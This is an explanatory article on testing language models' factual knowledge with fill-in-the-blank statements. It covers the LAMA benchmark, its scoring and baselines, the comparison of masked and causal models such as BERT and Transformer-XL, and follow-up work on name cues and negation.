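# Testing masked and causal language models for factual knowledge with fill-in-the-blank statements: the LAMA benchmark and what followed

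## How a fill-in-the-blank statement tests what a language model knows

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the words of a text. Engineers make one by adjusting its parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers, until it predicts the words in a very large body of writing. Much of that writing states facts, and some of them end up in the parameters. For example, a model that gives "Florence" a high probability after "Dante was born in" has, in some sense, stored Dante's birthplace. Factual probing is the attempt to measure how many such facts a model has stored.

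*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), the best-known fill-in-the-blank test of factual knowledge. LAMA takes facts from databases, turns each into a sentence with one word missing, and checks which word the model ranks first for the blank. BERT, a model trained to restore missing words, filled more blanks correctly than the models trained to predict the next word. Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether the training method explains that difference, and much of the conflict comes from details of the test.

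### Facts, templates and blanks

A knowledge base stores facts in a fixed form. Each fact is a fact triple, which links a subject to an object through a relation, as in (Dante, born in, Florence). Wikidata, an open knowledge base that volunteers edit and the Wikimedia Foundation hosts, held more than 123 million entries in October 2026. It gives each relation an identifier, such as P19 for place of birth or P37 for official language. Some relations take several objects for one subject, as with the occupation of Marie Curie, who was both a physicist and a chemist.

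To look up Barack Obama's birthplace in Wikidata, a user writes a query containing the identifiers for Obama and for "place of birth" and gets back exactly what the database holds. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with a language model, which takes only ordinary text and returns the most probable word, even if it is wrong. To test the model, the experimenter therefore has to put the triple into words.

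Fill-in-the-blank statements can be made from a template, a sentence pattern with one slot for the subject and one for the object, such as "[X] was born in [Y]". Filling in the subject and leaving the object blank gives a cloze statement, such as "Dante was born in ___". Each relation needs only one template, so 41 templates cover the roughly 34,000 Wikidata facts in the T-REx subset, the largest part of LAMA.

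Many researchers instead ask models direct questions, such as "Where was Dante born?" *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) defends the cloze form, arguing that question-answering tests also measure fluency and style, which cloze statements hold more nearly constant. Cloze statements also suited the models of 2019, which had only gone through pretraining, the long first stage of learning from unlabelled text. Pretraining had prepared them to predict a missing word in a sentence, but they usually needed fine-tuning to answer questions well. In this second stage, engineers adjust the model's parameters using labelled examples of one task.

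LAMA tests pretrained models without fine-tuning them. This keeps the measurement cleaner, because a model fine-tuned on question–answer pairs may have learned a correct answer from those pairs rather than from pretraining. In their survey *Give Me the Facts!*, Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) list this kind of overlap between training and test facts among the risks of adapting a model before probing it.

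Language models process text as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that includes common words whole and pieces from which rarer words are built. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, in which "flightless" becomes "flight" plus "##less". A single blank holds only one token, so LAMA includes only facts whose object is one token long. Petroni and colleagues accepted this limit because filling several blanks in a row requires extra settings, such as how to correct for the length of an answer, which would make it harder to tell what a model knows. They also had every model choose its answers from the same set of about 21,000 tokens, which all their models had in common.

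### Masked and causal models

A causal model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. Its probability for a whole text is a product of such predictions:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A masked model learns to restore a hidden token from the text on both sides, which means it estimates

p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁, wᵢ₊₁, …, wₙ)

for the hidden position i. The hiding is necessary. In a network with many layers that pass information in both directions, a token left in view would leak into its own prediction, and the network could simply copy it. Devlin and colleagues therefore select 15% of the tokens in each passage. If "hairy" is the selected token in "my dog is hairy", then 80% of the time a special mask symbol takes its place, 10% of the time a random word does ("my dog is apple"), and 10% of the time it stays as it is. The model has to recover "hairy"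 in every case. The mixture is there because the mask symbol never appears in later use, and a model trained on nothing else would be poorly prepared for ordinary text. Masked training also gets fewer predictions out of a passage, 15% of the tokens where causal training uses them all.

The difference in available context can matter a lot for a cloze statement. In "Dante was born in ___ in the year 1265," a masked model can use the year, while a causal model predicts the blank only from "Dante was born in". In principle, one can make a causal model's answer reflect the later words by trying each candidate in the blank and multiplying its probability by the probability of the rest of the sentence. Jiang and colleagues considered this calculation intractable over a full vocabulary and restricted their study to masked models. The calculation is easy enough with a short list of candidates, and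 BEAR, a 2024 benchmark, scores whole sentences so that it can compare both kinds of model.

Moving the blank to the end of the sentence removes most of this problem, but not all of it.

 

LAMA's statements end with a full stop, which indicates to a masked model that one token completes the sentence. A causal model doesn't receive that full stop, so it may predict a word that only begins a longer phrase. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) report this problem in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, where they tested GPT-2 on predicting the last word of long passages. Most of its errors were sensible continuations that could not end the sentence. Without changing the model, they raised its accuracy from 52.66% to 63.24% by filtering out stop words (such as "the" and "of").

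Four models recur in the experiments, all of them from 2018 and 2019 and long superseded:

- BERT is Google's masked model, with 110 million parameters in its base size and 340 million in its large one. Devlin and colleagues trained it on 3.3 billion words of English Wikipedia and books.
- RoBERTa is BERT with a better recipe. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, trained it for longer and on over 160 GB of text, against BERT's 16 GB.
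- GPT-2 is OpenAI's causal model, in four sizes from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Radford and colleagues trained it on 40 GB of web pages, from which they had removed every Wikipedia document.
- Transformer-XL is a causal model that Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer-XL*, designed to draw on longer stretches of preceding text. The version in LAMA had 257 million parameters and 103 million words of training text, about a thirtieth of BERT's.

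### From a blank to a score

Wikidata's triple (Mauritius, official language, English) shows the whole procedure. The template for the relation is "The official language of [X] is [Y]", which gives the cloze statement "The official language of Mauritius is ___". For BERT the experimenter puts the mask symbol in the blank and takes the network's output at that position; for a causal model, the output just before the blank. A final step converts that output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Petroni and colleagues print the five highest for BERT-large as log-probabilities. Read as natural logarithms, the usual convention, they convert to probabilities by raising e to each number:

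| Word | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| English | −0.6 | 55% |
| French | −0.9 | 41% |
| Arabic | −6.2 | 0.2% |
| Tamil | −6.7 | 0.1% |
| Malayalam | −7.0 | 0.1% |

English ranks first, so the fact counts as correct. The standard measure, precision at one (P@1), gives a fact 1 if the expected object ranks first and 0 otherwise. P@k gives 1 if the object is anywhere in the top k. Neither measure accounts for how close the probabilities are. If the triple had named French, BERT-large would have scored 0 on P@1 even though it gave the right word 41% of its probability.

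The measure also accepts only the exact word expected. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", BERT-large ranked "dogs" first, at 74%, and the expected "dog" third, at 9%, so it fails on P@1 but passes on P@3. Where a relation allows several objects, Petroni and colleagues remove the other known correct ones from the list before ranking, so that one correct answer does not lower the rank of another.

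A benchmark score is an average of these ones and zeros. Averaging over all facts gives each fact the same weight, so relations with more facts have more effect on the score. LAMA instead computes the share correct within each relation, then averages those shares. In LAMA's small Google-RE part, BERT-large got 16.1% of 2,937 birthplaces right, 1.4% of 1,825 birth dates and 14.0% of 765 places of death. The average over the three relations is 10.5%, and the average over all 5,527 facts is about 11.0%.

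Half a point matters little, but neither average corrects for relations in which one answer is far more common than the rest. Jiang and colleagues noticed that French is the answer to more than half of the native-language facts. The frequency baseline, which always gives each relation's most common answer, scores 22.0% averaged over relations. When they gave each distinct answer equal weight within its relation, it scored 2.2%.

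### What right and wrong answers show

Petroni and colleagues count a model as knowing a fact if it predicts the missing object in a fill-in-the-blank statement that expresses the fact. This definition is behavioural, so it leaves open how the model arrives at its prediction. They warn that BERT may have learned which names tend to occur together without any understanding.

A wrong answer is harder to interpret. Petroni and colleagues concede that another template would have worked better for some relations, and conclude that LAMA measures a lower bound on what a model knows. They defend using a single template by comparing the model to a knowledge base that stores a relation as "works-for". It returns nothing to a user who asks for "is-working-for", and this isn't considered a fault. The analogy seems to me only partly right.

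An experimenter can look up a knowledge base's valid identifiers but has to guess which wordings suit a given language model, because no list of them exists.

An example from Jiang and colleagues shows that a small change in wording can change the score. Given "DirectX is developed by ___", BERT ranked Intel first at 35% and Microsoft, the correct answer, second at 11.0%. Given "DirectX is created by ___", it ranked Microsoft first at 10.8%, because Intel had dropped to 10%. P@1 for this fact rose from 0 to 1, although the model's probability for the correct answer had barely changed.

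A LAMA score is a lower bound on what a model knows only to the extent that the model's correct answers reflect stored facts, and a baseline that ignores the subject can score 22%. Poor templates can therefore lower the score while lucky guesses raise it.

Recent work on much larger models supports the idea that a model can answer wrongly even when it has stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish encoding a fact from recalling it. Their main test of encoding resembles a cloze statement. They cut a Wikipedia passage off just before the object and have the model complete it. By this and a similar test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall 25–33% of them when answering questions. Part of that difference follows from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded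 if the model passes either of two tests, but as recalled only if it answers all four questions correctly. The definitions don't explain why the models did worse on questions that ran from object to subject than on direct ones, or why that disadvantage vanished when they could pick from multiple-choice options.

In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal states of each of three causal models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to judge whether an answer was correct. They then compared the classifier's ranking of candidate answers with rankings based on the model's output probabilities. The classifier ranked answers better, by a relative 40% on average. In 9% of questions, it ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. The classifier was trained on about 2,000 questions about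 the same four relations, which may explain part of its advantage. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a test that needs no classifier. The test supplies the first token of the answer and has the model produce the rest, with incorrect first tokens as a control.

When comparing models, the size of the hidden portion matters less than whether it is the same for each. Gekhman and colleagues found that it was 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma, two causal models of similar size tested on the same kind of questions. If it can vary that much among causal models, it can also vary between masked and causal ones. A higher P@1 for BERT shows that it gave more correct answers with LAMA's templates, but this means BERT holds more facts only if those templates, and the position of the blank in them, suit both kinds of model equally well.

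## The 2019 LAMA experiment

Petroni and colleagues tested six pretrained models on 51,329 facts to find out how much factual knowledge the models held as released, and how they compared with older methods of extracting facts from text. Two of the models are causal (Transformer-XL and fairseq-fconv) and two are masked (BERT-base and BERT-large). The other two are versions of ELMo, which pairs a causal network that runs forwards through the text with one that runs backwards. Petroni and colleagues did not design the experiment to compare masked with causal training, though readers may naturally use the results that way.

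### The facts and their sentences

The facts come from four sources, which differ in how a fact becomes a cloze statement:

| Source | Facts | Relations | Origin of the cloze statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 3 | One hand-written template per relation |
| T-REx | 34,039 | 41 | One hand-written template per relation |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 16 | An existing sentence with the object hidden |
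| SQuAD | 305 | – | A question rewritten by hand as a statement |

Google-RE contains about 60,000 facts that people extracted from Wikipedia by hand, each with the short piece of Wikipedia text that supports it. The facts cover five relations. Petroni and colleagues kept place of birth, date of birth and place of death, and left out the other two because their objects are mostly several tokens long.

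T-REx is much larger. Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2018) built it by using software to match Wikidata triples with sentences from the opening sections of 3.09 million Wikipedia articles. This gave them 11 million matches in 642 relations. In a test sample, 97.8% of the matches were correct. LAMA uses 41 of the relations, with at most 1,000 facts from each.

ConceptNet supplies common-sense facts, such as that ravens can fly. Its oldest part consists of sentences from the Open Mind Common Sense project. For each fact, Petroni and colleagues looked for one of these sentences that contained both the subject and the object, and hid the object. The wording therefore varies from fact to fact, and many blanks have several sensible answers. For "Time is ___", the expected word was "finite", but BERT-large's top three predictions were "short", "passing" and "precious".

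SQuAD is a question-answering dataset. Petroni and colleagues picked 305 of its questions that make sense without the accompanying passage and have a one-token answer, then rewrote them as fill-in-the-blank statements. For example, "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by ___".

Petroni and colleagues used 44 templates for Google-RE and T-REx, all of which leave the object blank. They never hide the relation, because its wording usually takes several tokens and can vary in many acceptable ways. The approach has long outlasted the models it was first used on. The multilingual dataset mLAMA, which is of the same type, dates from the years when masked models dominated, and researchers now use it on causal ones. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) argues that mLAMA's often ungrammatical sentences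 make causal models appear to know less than they do.

LAMA removes other known correct objects before ranking, which can decide whether a fact counts as correct. For "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with ___", the expected object is Uganda. BERT-large ranked India first and Uganda second, and Kenya does have diplomatic relations with India. If the list of known facts includes India, LAMA removes it, Uganda moves up to first place, and the fact counts as correct. Otherwise, a true answer counts as an error.

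*KAMEL*, a 2022 benchmark, says that LAMA marks "Indonesian" wrong when the question is which language Barack Obama speaks and the expected answer is "English", although he speaks both. Under the rule in the LAMA paper, this should happen only if Indonesian is missing from the list of correct answers.

### Reading the six models

The six models, all long superseded, differ in the context they use, in size and in training text:

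| Model | Context for each prediction | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| fairseq-fconv | Left | 324 million | 103 million words of Wikipedia |
| Transformer-XL | Left | 257 million | The same |
| ELMo | Left and right, separately | 93.6 million | 800 million words of news |
| ELMo 5.5B | Left and right, separately | 93.6 million | 5.5 billion words of Wikipedia and news |
| BERT-base | Both sides together | 110 million | 3.3 billion words of Wikipedia and books |
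| BERT-large | Both sides together | 340 million | The same |

The models also differ in architecture. BERT and Transformer-XL are Transformers, in which each position can draw directly on every other position available to it. Fairseq-fconv uses convolutions, which combine neighbouring tokens within a fixed-width window. ELMo uses LSTMs, an older design that processes one token at a time and updates a running summary.

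Petroni and colleagues read the causal models just before the blank and BERT at the mask symbol. ELMo needed both of its networks. The forward one predicts the blank from the token before it and the backward one from the token after it, and the two probabilities are averaged:

p(w) = ½ × [p_forward(w | text before the blank) + p_backward(w | text after the blank)]

All six then ranked the same 21,000 or so tokens.

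Averaging the forward and backward networks' probabilities probably lowered ELMo's scores. Petroni and colleagues print example statements for 23 of the T-REx relations, and in 20 of them the blank comes last. The backward network's only context is then the full stop, so half of the average depends only on which words tend to end sentences. For example, if the forward network gives "Florence" 4% and "him" almost nothing, while the backward network gives "him" 5% and "Florence" almost nothing, the average puts "him" first, at 2.5% against 2%. Petroni and colleagues don't report scores for the forward network alone, so it is hard to tell how many points ELMo lost this way.

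### The baselines

The frequency baseline uses answer counts from the test data that no model had. Its score is therefore the highest a model could reach by always giving the same answer for a relation. A model can score lower and still know some of the facts.

Relation extraction, the standard way to build a knowledge base from text, turns sentences into subject-relation-object triples. Petroni and colleagues used an extractor that Sorokin and Gurevych had trained on Wikipedia sentences labelled with Wikidata relations, and gave it the sentences known to express the test facts. To answer a query, they looked up the subject among the extracted triples and ranked the objects by the extractor's confidence.

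This requires entity linking, or working out which database entry a name in the text refers to. The naive version of the baseline accepts only exact string matches. In the oracle version, if the extractor finds any triple with the right relation in a sentence, Petroni and colleagues treat its subject and object as the correct ones. For example, an extractor that read "Dante was born in Florence and died in Ravenna" and wrongly concluded that Dante was born in Ravenna would still get credit for Florence.

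DrQA is a question-answering system that first finds relevant Wikipedia articles by matching words, then uses a neural network to pick the answer out of them. For the comparison with language models, Petroni and colleagues limited it to one-token answers.

### Results

The scores are P@1 in per cent, averaged over relations where there are several:

| | Google-RE | T-REx | ConceptNet | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
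| Frequency baseline | 4.4 | 22.0 | 4.8 | – |
| Relation extraction, naive linking | 1.2 | 6.1 | – | – |
| Relation extraction, oracle linking | 7.6 | 33.8 | – | – |
| DrQA | – | – | – | 37.5 |
| fairseq-fconv | 2.6 | 8.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Transformer-XL | 1.6 | 18.3 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| ELMo | 2.0 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo 5.5B | 3.0 | 7.1 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| BERT-base | 9.8 | 31.1 | 15.6 | 14.1 |
| BERT-large | 10.5 | 32.3 | 19.2 | 17.4 |

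BERT-large scores highest of the six models on every source, followed by BERT-base. On T-REx, BERT-large leads Transformer-XL, the better of the causal models, by 14 points. Only the two BERT models beat the frequency baseline there.

At the time, the more surprising result was how close BERT-large came to the relation extraction baseline. Without access to any text during the test, it scored 2.9 points above the oracle version on Google-RE and 1.5 points below it on T-REx. But most of the baseline's score depends on the oracle, and with naive linking it falls from 33.8% to 6.1% on T-REx. BERT-large thus matched a system that was given the right sentences and many of the right answers, which is impressive, although nobody could have used that system in practice.

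On SQuAD, DrQA answered more than twice as many questions correctly as BERT-large. The gap narrows if the correct answer may be anywhere in the top ten, with DrQA at 63.5% and BERT-large at 57.1%. DrQA had an advantage on SQuAD because its second stage was trained on SQuAD's training questions. Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, later turned the templates into questions and ran DrQA on the other sources. It scored 25.8% on T-REx, below BERT-large, but 43.3% on Google-RE, about four times BERT-large's score.

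The same follow-up helps to explain BERT-large's worst result, its 1.4% score on birth dates. When Petroni and colleagues gave the model the matching Wikipedia passage along with the cloze statement, it got 98.1% of the dates right. The template was evidently clear enough, and BERT can answer with a year. Without the passage, it either didn't have the date or couldn't recall it from the person's name alone.

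### Results by type of relation

Petroni and colleagues sort the T-REx relations into three types. In a one-to-one relation, such as "capital of", each subject has one object, which no other subject shares. In a many-to-one relation, such as place of birth, many subjects can share an object. In a many-to-many relation, such as diplomatic relations, subjects can also have several objects.

| Type | Relations | Facts | Frequency baseline | fairseq-fconv | Transformer-XL | BERT-base | BERT-large |
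|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 2 | 937 | 1.8 | 17.0 | 36.5 | 68.0 | 74.5 |
| Many-to-one | 23 | 20,006 | 23.9 | 6.1 | 18.0 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| Many-to-many | 16 | 13,096 | 22.0 | 12.0 | 16.5 | 24.7 | 24.3 |

BERT-large's overall score is the average over the 41 relations:

(2 × 74.5 + 23 × 34.2 + 16 × 24.3) / 41 = 1,324.4 / 41 = 32.3

The two one-to-one relations contain under 3% of the facts but contribute 3.6 of BERT-large's 32.3 points. BERT-large leads the frequency baseline by 10.3 points overall, and about a third of that lead comes from these two relations. On the 16 many-to-many relations the lead is only a little over 2 points, so always guessing each relation's most common answer would do nearly as well as BERT-large.

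The one-to-one relations give the clearest evidence of stored facts, because giving the same answer every time gets almost nothing right. Transformer-XL scored 36.5% on them, so it had learned some facts, even though its overall score was below the frequency baseline. BERT-large scored about twice as high. Its lead over Transformer-XL was smaller on many-to-one relations (16 points) and many-to-many relations (8 points), but the overall 14-point gap doesn't come from any single type of relation.

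### Which facts BERT-large got right

BERT-large's wrong answers were usually of the right type. For the developer of JDK, a software kit for the Java language, it predicted IBM, Intel and Microsoft when the expected answer was Oracle. For the party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes, it ranked "Labour" first, with a probability of 27%, and the expected "Labor" fifth, at about 6%. Across T-REx, the correct object was among BERT's top ten predictions about 60% of the time and among its top hundred about 80%.

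To see how the facts BERT-large predicts correctly differ from the rest, Petroni and colleagues correlated its P@1 on T-REx with several properties of each fact. A correlation of 1 means a perfect increasing linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Property | Correlation with P@1 |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the model's first choice | 0.42 |
| Similarity of the subject's and object's word vectors | 0.31 |
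| Mentions of the object in the training text | 0.20 |
| Number of words in the subject | 0.12 |
| Mentions of the subject in the training text | −0.05 |

BERT-large's top prediction was correct more often when the model gave it a high probability. Petroni and colleagues call this correlation strong, but a value of 0.42 is compatible with many confident errors, such as "dogs" for "dog".

Accuracy varied with how often the object of a fact was mentioned in the training text, but not with how often the subject was. This is odd, because a model that learned each fact from sentences about the subject should do better on subjects mentioned often. A tendency to give common answers would produce this pattern, and would improve accuracy on relations where a few answers are very common. The counts are approximate, since BERT's exact training text was not public and Petroni and colleagues had to reconstruct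 it from the same sources. Later research found a clearer effect of frequency. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) cites evidence that recall improves with an entity's frequency in the training text, and that rare entities remain difficult even for large models.

### Training text and the gap

BERT had far more training text than the causal models, but the difference in what that text covered may matter more than the difference in length. Both causal models were trained on WikiText-103, a collection of articles that Wikipedia's editors had rated "Good" or "Featured" (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016, *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*). Its training portion has 28,475 articles, less than 1% of the number whose abstracts supplied the T-REx facts (3.09 million). It will have included more than 1% of those facts, because facts also appear outside the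 article on their subject. But BERT was trained on English Wikipedia as a whole, so its training text probably included most of the sentences from which LAMA's facts come.

WikiText-103 has another drawback for this test. Merity and colleagues kept only words that occur at least three times and replaced the rest with a symbol for "unknown". A model with that vocabulary receives the same symbol for every rare surname, so it can't match a birthplace to one person among thousands. This may be one reason Transformer-XL got only 2.7% of the birthplaces in Google-RE right. BERT splits rare names into pieces, which keeps them distinct.

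Petroni and colleagues state that they compared only what the released models contained, not how well different architectures and training objectives capture the knowledge in a given body of text. They suspected that BERT benefited from its larger training text, and added WikiText-103 to the material for the relation extractor. The extractor's score didn't change significantly. This result bears on the comparison between BERT and relation extraction, but is little evidence of how Transformer-XL would have done with 3.3 billion words.

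ELMo 5.5B is the best evidence that training data alone doesn't explain the differences in the models' scores. According to AllenNLP, the project that released it, the model was trained on 1.9 billion tokens of Wikipedia and 3.6 billion of news. That is more text than BERT was trained on, and ELMo 5.5B has nearly as many parameters as BERT-base, yet it scored 7.1% on T-REx against BERT-base's 31.1%.

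This result doesn't show that masked training made the difference. ELMo is also an LSTM, while BERT is a Transformer, and averaging ELMo's forward and backward predictions puts it at a disadvantage when the blank comes last. ELMo's score also depends heavily on the details of the test. *CoLAKE* (2020) repeated the T-REx test with a somewhat smaller answer vocabulary and got 0.3% for ELMo 5.5B, while BERT-base stayed close to its original score, at 32.5%.

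Three pairs of models in the LAMA results differ in fewer respects:

- ELMo and ELMo 5.5B have the same design and size. Moving from 800 million words of news to 5.5 billion words that include Wikipedia raised the T-REx score by 2.4 points.
- BERT-base and BERT-large share their training text and objective. Tripling the number of parameters added 1.2 points.
- Fairseq-fconv and Transformer-XL are both causal and share their training text. The Transformer scored 9.4 points more, despite having fewer parameters.

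Of these differences, the type of network had the largest effect. ELMo 5.5B's low score is therefore weaker evidence for masked training, since its LSTMs could be the cause. No two models differ only in training objective. The closest pair, BERT-base and Transformer-XL, are both Transformers but also differ in training text, vocabulary and size.

The *CoLAKE* test also included RoBERTa-base, which scored 24.7% on T-REx, nearly 8 points below BERT-base, although it was trained on about ten times as much text. Both are masked Transformers, so something other than the training objective can change a LAMA score by more than half the gap between BERT-large and Transformer-XL.

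Data like LAMA's can't show where a correct answer came from, however many models one tests. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* points out that LAMA and its successors were built only for evaluation. None provides facts in a form that lets researchers systematically remove them from the training text, which they would need to do to trace an answer to its source.

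### Why GPT-1 and GPT-2 are missing

The results do not include the best-known causal models of the time. Petroni and colleagues left out GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT models, because its vocabulary has only lower-case tokens. LAMA's shared vocabulary distinguishes "Florence" from "florence", so GPT-1 could not have ranked the same list.

They left out GPT-2 because of its performance on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. The largest GPT-2 answered 4.1% correctly, but OpenAI had not released it. The small public version answered less than 1%. OpenAI was releasing the model in stages, and by the time the LAMA paper appeared in September 2019, versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters were also available. The largest followed that November.

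The small GPT-2 model's result on Natural Questions was weak grounds for leaving it out. That test requires a model to write a complete answer, whereas LAMA only requires it to rank single tokens, so a model that fails Natural Questions can still do reasonably well on LAMA. Including GPT-2 would have shown how a causal Transformer trained on far more than 103 million words performs on the same templates, although the comparison would still not have been fair, because OpenAI had removed Wikipedia from GPT-2's training text. The code that Facebook Research published for LAMA includes interfaces for GPT-1 and RoBERTa, but the paper reports no scores for either.

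The 2020 follow-up gives some indirect evidence about a larger causal model, which had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on news. Petroni and colleagues had it write five sentences in response to each LAMA question, then gave BERT-large those sentences along with the cloze statement. On T-REx, this corrected BERT-large's answer for 7.0% of the facts and spoiled it for 8.2%. Control passages about a different subject corrected 3.3% and spoiled 3.7%. The generated text spoiled more answers than it corrected, but it corrected about twice as many as the control passages did, so the causal model seems to have held some facts that BERT-large could not recall by itself.

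### Ten Wikipedia sentences for each fact

Because each relation has a single template, a low score may be due only to the template's wording. Petroni and colleagues checked this on up to 100 random facts from each T-REx relation. For each fact, they took ten Wikipedia sentences that express it, hid the object in each, and recorded how high the model ranked the correct word.

Both BERT models and ELMo 5.5B ranked the correct object close to the top on average, and their rankings varied less from one sentence to another than those of the other models, including the two causal ones. Petroni and colleagues conclude that BERT-large is more robust to the phrasing of a query, but note that BERT and ELMo 5.5B had trained on more of Wikipedia and may have seen these sentences.

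The original ELMo complicates that explanation because it had trained only on news but came close to BERT, which surprised Petroni and colleagues. On the templates it had done worse than either causal model, scoring 4.7% on T-REx. The position of the blank probably explains the change. In an ordinary sentence the object can be anywhere, so ELMo's backward network usually has words after the blank to work with, instead of only a full stop.

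Ordinary sentences put a causal model at a further disadvantage when the subject follows the blank. If the sentence is "Florence was the birthplace of Dante" and the blank replaces "Florence", the model has to predict the first word without having seen Dante's name, so it can't use anything it has stored about Dante. Some of the variation that Petroni and colleagues measured in the causal models must come from sentences like this one. The test therefore can't separate a model's robustness to phrasing from its access to the text after the blank.

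## Whether correct answers reflect knowledge or surface cues

BERT-large filled about a third of the T-REx blanks correctly, but P@1 counts a lucky guess the same as a recalled fact. A model can guess well by using the subject's name or the template's wording, or by favoring common answers. Several groups have changed LAMA to remove one of these cues or make it misleading, then measured how far the scores fall. Most of them tested only masked models, so their results mainly concern how far to trust a LAMA score, and only a few concern the gap between BERT and Transformer-XL.

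### Names that give the answer away

Given "The native language of Jean Marais is ___", BERT-base correctly ranks "French" first, but it ranks "Italian" first for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) lists three more French-speaking actors whose native language the model got wrong. It predicted Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane. BERT-base apparently based its predictions on the names. Such predictions score well on LAMA because people with Italian-sounding names often speak Italian.

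To find out how much such guesses contribute, Poerner and colleagues deleted the facts in Google-RE and T-REx that a name makes easy. They called the remainder LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names". They used two filters:

- The string filter deletes a fact if the answer is part of the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". This removed 12% of all facts, and 81% of those about manufacturers.
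- The person-name filter uses BERT's own associations. For Jean Marais, it gives BERT the statement "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", then the same statement with "Marais". If "French" is among the top three predictions for either name, the fact goes. The filter covers seven relations, and removed 58% of the native-language facts and 56% of the nationality facts.

BERT lost between a quarter and a third of its score. The figures are P@1 in per cent, averaged over the relations of both sources:

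| | BERT-base | BERT-large | BERT-base, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facts | 29.2 | 30.6 | 29.1 |
| After the string filter | 22.3 | 24.6 | 29.2 |
| After both filters (LAMA-UHN) | 20.2 | 23.0 | 28.2 |

A drop alone doesn't show that BERT had been guessing, because the remaining facts could be harder. The last column helps rule this out. Poerner and colleagues replaced the subject's name with a vector from Wikipedia2Vec, a system that learns a list of numbers for each Wikipedia article from its words and links. A linear transformation converts these vectors into a form that BERT can use without further training. BERT then receives the subject's identity but not the spelling of its name, and its score hardly falls. The remaining facts are evidently not much harder for a model that can't use the name.

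LAMA-UHN probably also leaves out some facts that BERT had stored, since a fact can be both stored and easy to guess. Its score measures how well BERT does where names don't help, not the share of answers that BERT recalled.

*K-Adapter* (2020), a paper on adding knowledge to RoBERTa, reports results on LAMA-UHN for a causal model as well:

| | Transformer-XL | BERT-large | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
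| T-REx, all facts | 19.5 | 33.9 | 14.4 |
| T-REx, LAMA-UHN | 12.6 | 26.2 | 13.6 |
| Google-RE, all facts | 1.8 | 12.1 | 10.3 |
| Google-RE, LAMA-UHN | 1.3 | 6.5 | 5.2 |

After filtering, BERT and Transformer-XL both lose seven or eight points on T-REx, so helpful names explain almost none of the gap between them. On Google-RE, helpful names may explain about half of the gap, although Transformer-XL scored less than two points there even before filtering. The person-name filter also targets BERT's associations, not Transformer-XL's, so it probably removed more of BERT's lucky guesses. If so, the remaining gap on T-REx, if anything, underestimates BERT's advantage.

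The name used for a subject can also change a model's answer even when it doesn't hint at the correct one. BERT-large completes "The capital of the U.S. is ___" with "Washington", but with "America" in place of "the U.S." it predicts "Chicago". In *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022) collected up to five names for each subject and measured how often a model's prediction stayed the same under all of them. The average was below 40% for BERT-large, RoBERTa-large, the largest GPT-2 and BART-large, a model trained to rebuild corrupted text. Some of the names are obscure, such as "Cathay" for China, and a change from one wrong answer to another also counts as instability. Still, the result for GPT-2, a causal model, shows that sensitivity to names is not limited to masked training.

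### Negated statements and misleading words

If a model completes "Birds can ___" with "fly" because it has learned something about birds, it should complete "Birds cannot ___" differently. BERT-large gives "fly" a probability of 61% in the first statement and 74% in the second. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted a negation into all of LAMA's templates and questions, and into about 3,000 of the ConceptNet sentences, and measured the percentage of cases in which a model's first choice stayed the same. A high percentage is bad, assuming that a statement and its negation have different correct answers.

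The table gives these percentages for T-REx. The last row weights the three types by their number of relations.

| Type of relation | Transformer-XL | ELMo 5.5B | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 88.7 | 56.5 | 35.7 | 22.7 |
| Many-to-one | 46.6 | 89.4 | 52.1 | 45.0 |
| Many-to-many | 44.2 | 80.5 | 58.8 | 54.2 |
| All 41 relations | 47.7 | 84.3 | 53.9 | 47.5 |

Kassner and Schütze conclude that BERT handles negation best but still fails on most statements. But on average, Transformer-XL kept its first choice when a statement was negated about as often as BERT-large did. BERT-large did much better on the two one-to-one relations and somewhat worse on the 16 many-to-many ones. ELMo's figures are high partly because its backward network has no access to a "not" that comes before the blank.

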